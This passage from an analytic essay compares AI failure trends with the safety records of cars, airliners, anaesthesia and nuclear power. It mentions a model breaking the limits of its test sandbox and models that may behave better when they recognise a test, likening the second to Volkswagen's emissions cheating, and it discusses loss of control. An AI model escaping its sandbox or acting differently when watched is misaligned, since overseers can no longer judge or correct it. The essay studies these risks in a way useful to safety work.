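| 8 months | 35% | 41% more |
| 12 months | 50% | Twice as many |

With an eight-month cycle, the system becomes nearly three times as safe per use but still has 41% more accidents. American roads followed the same pattern more slowly before 1972. Under a power law, yearly accidents also keep rising if use grows at a steady rate and the learning exponent is below 1.

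New models bring new faults. If use doubles in six months and repairs halve the rate of accidents per use, the number of accidents stays level. But if a new model adds back a fifth of the original rate, the rate falls by only 30% and the number of accidents grows by 40%.

Heavier use helps developers find a fault sooner but doesn't speed up the repair. Suppose a fault causes one accident per million tasks, developers notice it after ten accidents, and the repair takes 60 days. At a million tasks a day, they notice after ten days, and the fault causes 70 accidents. At ten million a day, they notice after one day, but the fault causes 610. Sixty days is realistic for difficult faults, since PHP's repair in 2026 took ten weeks. A company can avoid most of these accidents by withdrawing the model or going back to an older one, if its customers can manage without the new one.

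AI use can't keep doubling every six months for long. Once growth slows, as it did for driving after 1972, even slow improvement in safety brings the accident toll down. But AI agents, unlike cars, can work without taking up anyone's time, so their use may keep growing until computing power or demand runs short.

### Airliners change slowly and AI models do not

Regulators have to judge whether a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, but testing a single system for the billion hours that their standard implies would take more than 114,000 years. Officially, engineers instead test the parts and calculate how unlikely it is that all the backups fail together. The sociologist John Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that such calculations can't justify so much confidence, because tests never match real conditions exactly and backups can fail for a shared reason.

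He answers that regulators really rely on the record of earlier airliners, which new ones closely resemble. Long service exposes rare faults, investigators work out how to fix them, and slow changes in design keep those fixes relevant. After the Comet crashes of the 1950s, for example, engineers learned that cracks could start at the corners of windows, a problem that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Manufacturers also put fly-by-wire controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Concorde was too different to benefit much from this experience, and reactors are too few and too varied to build up a similar record.

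By this standard, AI models are more like Concorde than like the next Boeing. Developers replace them every few months, and a new model can behave very differently from the last. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, broke the limits of Anthropic's test sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had. The older model's record would have been a poor forecast of the newer one's behaviour, and a change for the worse could be just as hard to foresee.

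The pace of change is also increasing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

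METR's finding somewhat weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case. In their 2025 follow-up, they thought that AI was nowhere close to improving itself, and acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if AI reached that point. AI that helps human researchers does not yet do this. Their main argument also doesn't depend on the pace of research, since they expect laws, habits and organisations to slow AI's effects.

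The best reply to Downer is that AI models build up a track record very quickly. By the rule of three, three million tasks without a serious failure show with 95% confidence that a model seriously fails less than once in a million tasks, and a popular model can handle that many in a day. Even a model that is used for only six months can therefore build up a long record in common situations. But those six months may not include a financial crisis or a war, and attackers may need longer to find the model's weak points.

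Developers could also keep the software and safeguards around a model stable when they replace the model. This would help, but similarity can give false confidence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing defended the 737 MAX's MCAS software by citing its good record in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

### One flaw in every copy

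Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Shared models needn't increase the average number of failures, but they make the worst year much worse. Suppose that each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have one in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never do. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, then on average no company has a failure in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 have one in the remaining year.

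Both cases average ten failures a year. But someone who watched the companies with the shared model for 20 years would have an 82% chance of seeing no failures, and might conclude that the technology was safe.

A shared flaw also needs only one repair, and regulators can ground a whole fleet, as they did with the 737 MAX. Airlines could fly other planes in the meantime. Withdrawing an AI model would be harder if hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on it and had no substitute ready.

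Earlier technologies also had fewer uses. The same AI model may draft contracts, write software and summarise medical records, so its failure rate in one job may be a poor guide to its failure rate in another. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to handle each industry separately, much as aviation regulators hold AI to existing safety standards. That should work for faults in how a hospital or an airline uses AI, but it is less suited to a fault in the model itself, which may appear in several industries at once without any one regulator seeing the pattern.

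*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy object that AI has far more uses, is harder to detect and changes faster than nuclear technology. Hatz replies that a comparison can be valuable even when the technologies differ, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defence of drawing ideas from nuclear technology, but using its accident rate to estimate AI's requires the two technologies to be much more similar.

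### Fewer failures, but worse ones

Cars did much the same job in 1990 as in 1930, while AI systems keep taking on harder work. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it quadruples during one eight-month learning cycle, so some of that cycle's lessons come from agents that did much shorter tasks.

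The harm from one failure may grow as a result. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which allegedly lost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also sued AI companies over deaths. These few lawsuits suggest that the largest losses are growing, but they can't show how the typical failure is changing.

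Harm per task is the failure rate multiplied by the average harm per failure. If the failure rate halves but the average harm per failure triples, harm per task rises by 50%. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

Frequency and severity can also fall together. In the United States, anaesthesia killed about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s and one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of malpractice claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. More capable AI can also find faults before they cause harm. But anaesthetists were doing much the same job in 1995 as in 1975, so their record is a better guide to an AI system whose job stays the same than to one that keeps gaining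 new capabilities.

### Systems that may recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a boiler, may behave better when it detects signs of a test. This makes the low failure rate of Mythos 5.2 hard to interpret.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, noting that researchers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent. The company programmed them to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution only during those tests, and researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Monitoring AI systems in real use could similarly show whether they behave differently than in tests. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that code on purpose, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Monitoring also finds the problem only after people have started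 to rely on the system.

Waiting for better tests also has a downside. A 2017 RAND report, cited by Semafor, found that releasing automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for much better ones. The argument for early release is strong for robotaxis, because their crash record on real roads can be compared fairly reliably with that of human drivers. It is weaker for a system whose safety record comes mostly from tests that it may recognise as tests.

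### Failures too large to learn from

With earlier technologies, accident rates fell because people survived the accidents and made changes afterwards. Some experts fear AI disasters that would leave little chance to do so, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced systems, which at worst could kill everyone. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover almost none of the damage from AI disasters costing more than about $50 billion.

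A clean record is very weak evidence about the risk of AI catastrophes. By the rule of three, four years without one rule out only rates above 0.75 a year, at 95% confidence. Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so any record that people can read will show no extinction, however high the risk was.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system pursues goals that nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They also expect a system that misreads its instructions to fail in small jobs long before anyone gives it power. This is plausible for simple misunderstandings, but less so for a system that behaves well until it has more freedom. They leave military AI out of their analysis and accept that a very powerful company could do enormous damage before its failures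 put it out of business.

Kroll and colleagues are hopeful for a different reason. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards before past disasters and failed to act, so an AI catastrophe might have warning signs too. But warning signs don't always prevent a disaster. NASA launched Challenger even though engineers knew that O-rings had eroded on earlier shuttle flights.

Experts can sometimes estimate a rare risk without a long record. In the 1970s, according to Trout and colleagues, insurers put serious reactor incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this roughly right. That estimate is several times higher than the historical rate of core melts, so "serious" presumably included lesser accidents. The insurers could learn from smaller failures, but there may be no such failures to learn from for an entirely new kind of AI disaster.

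### Predicting frequency and severity

The historical curves give some reason to expect fewer failures per task over time, at least for faults that are common, noticeable and fixable, such as an invented refund policy. The failure rate could halve within months or take years to do so, and the total number of failures could rise for a long time meanwhile. The curves are much less useful for errors that users don't notice, such as a plausible mistake in a medical summary, because developers can't learn from errors that nobody reports.

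Trends in accident severity varied. The average steamboat explosion became deadlier as boats grew. The typical nuclear accident came to cost less, while the most expensive ones came to cost more.

As with data breaches, more accidents also make an extreme one more likely. If AI losses had as heavy a tail as nuclear accident costs, doubling the number of accidents would typically make the largest one about 3.5 times as costly, even if the systems did not change. Nobody has measured this tail for AI. What people allow a system to do is probably a better guide to how bad its failures could be. An agent that can move money or control a power grid can do far more damage in one mistake than a chatbot that drafts emails for a person to check.
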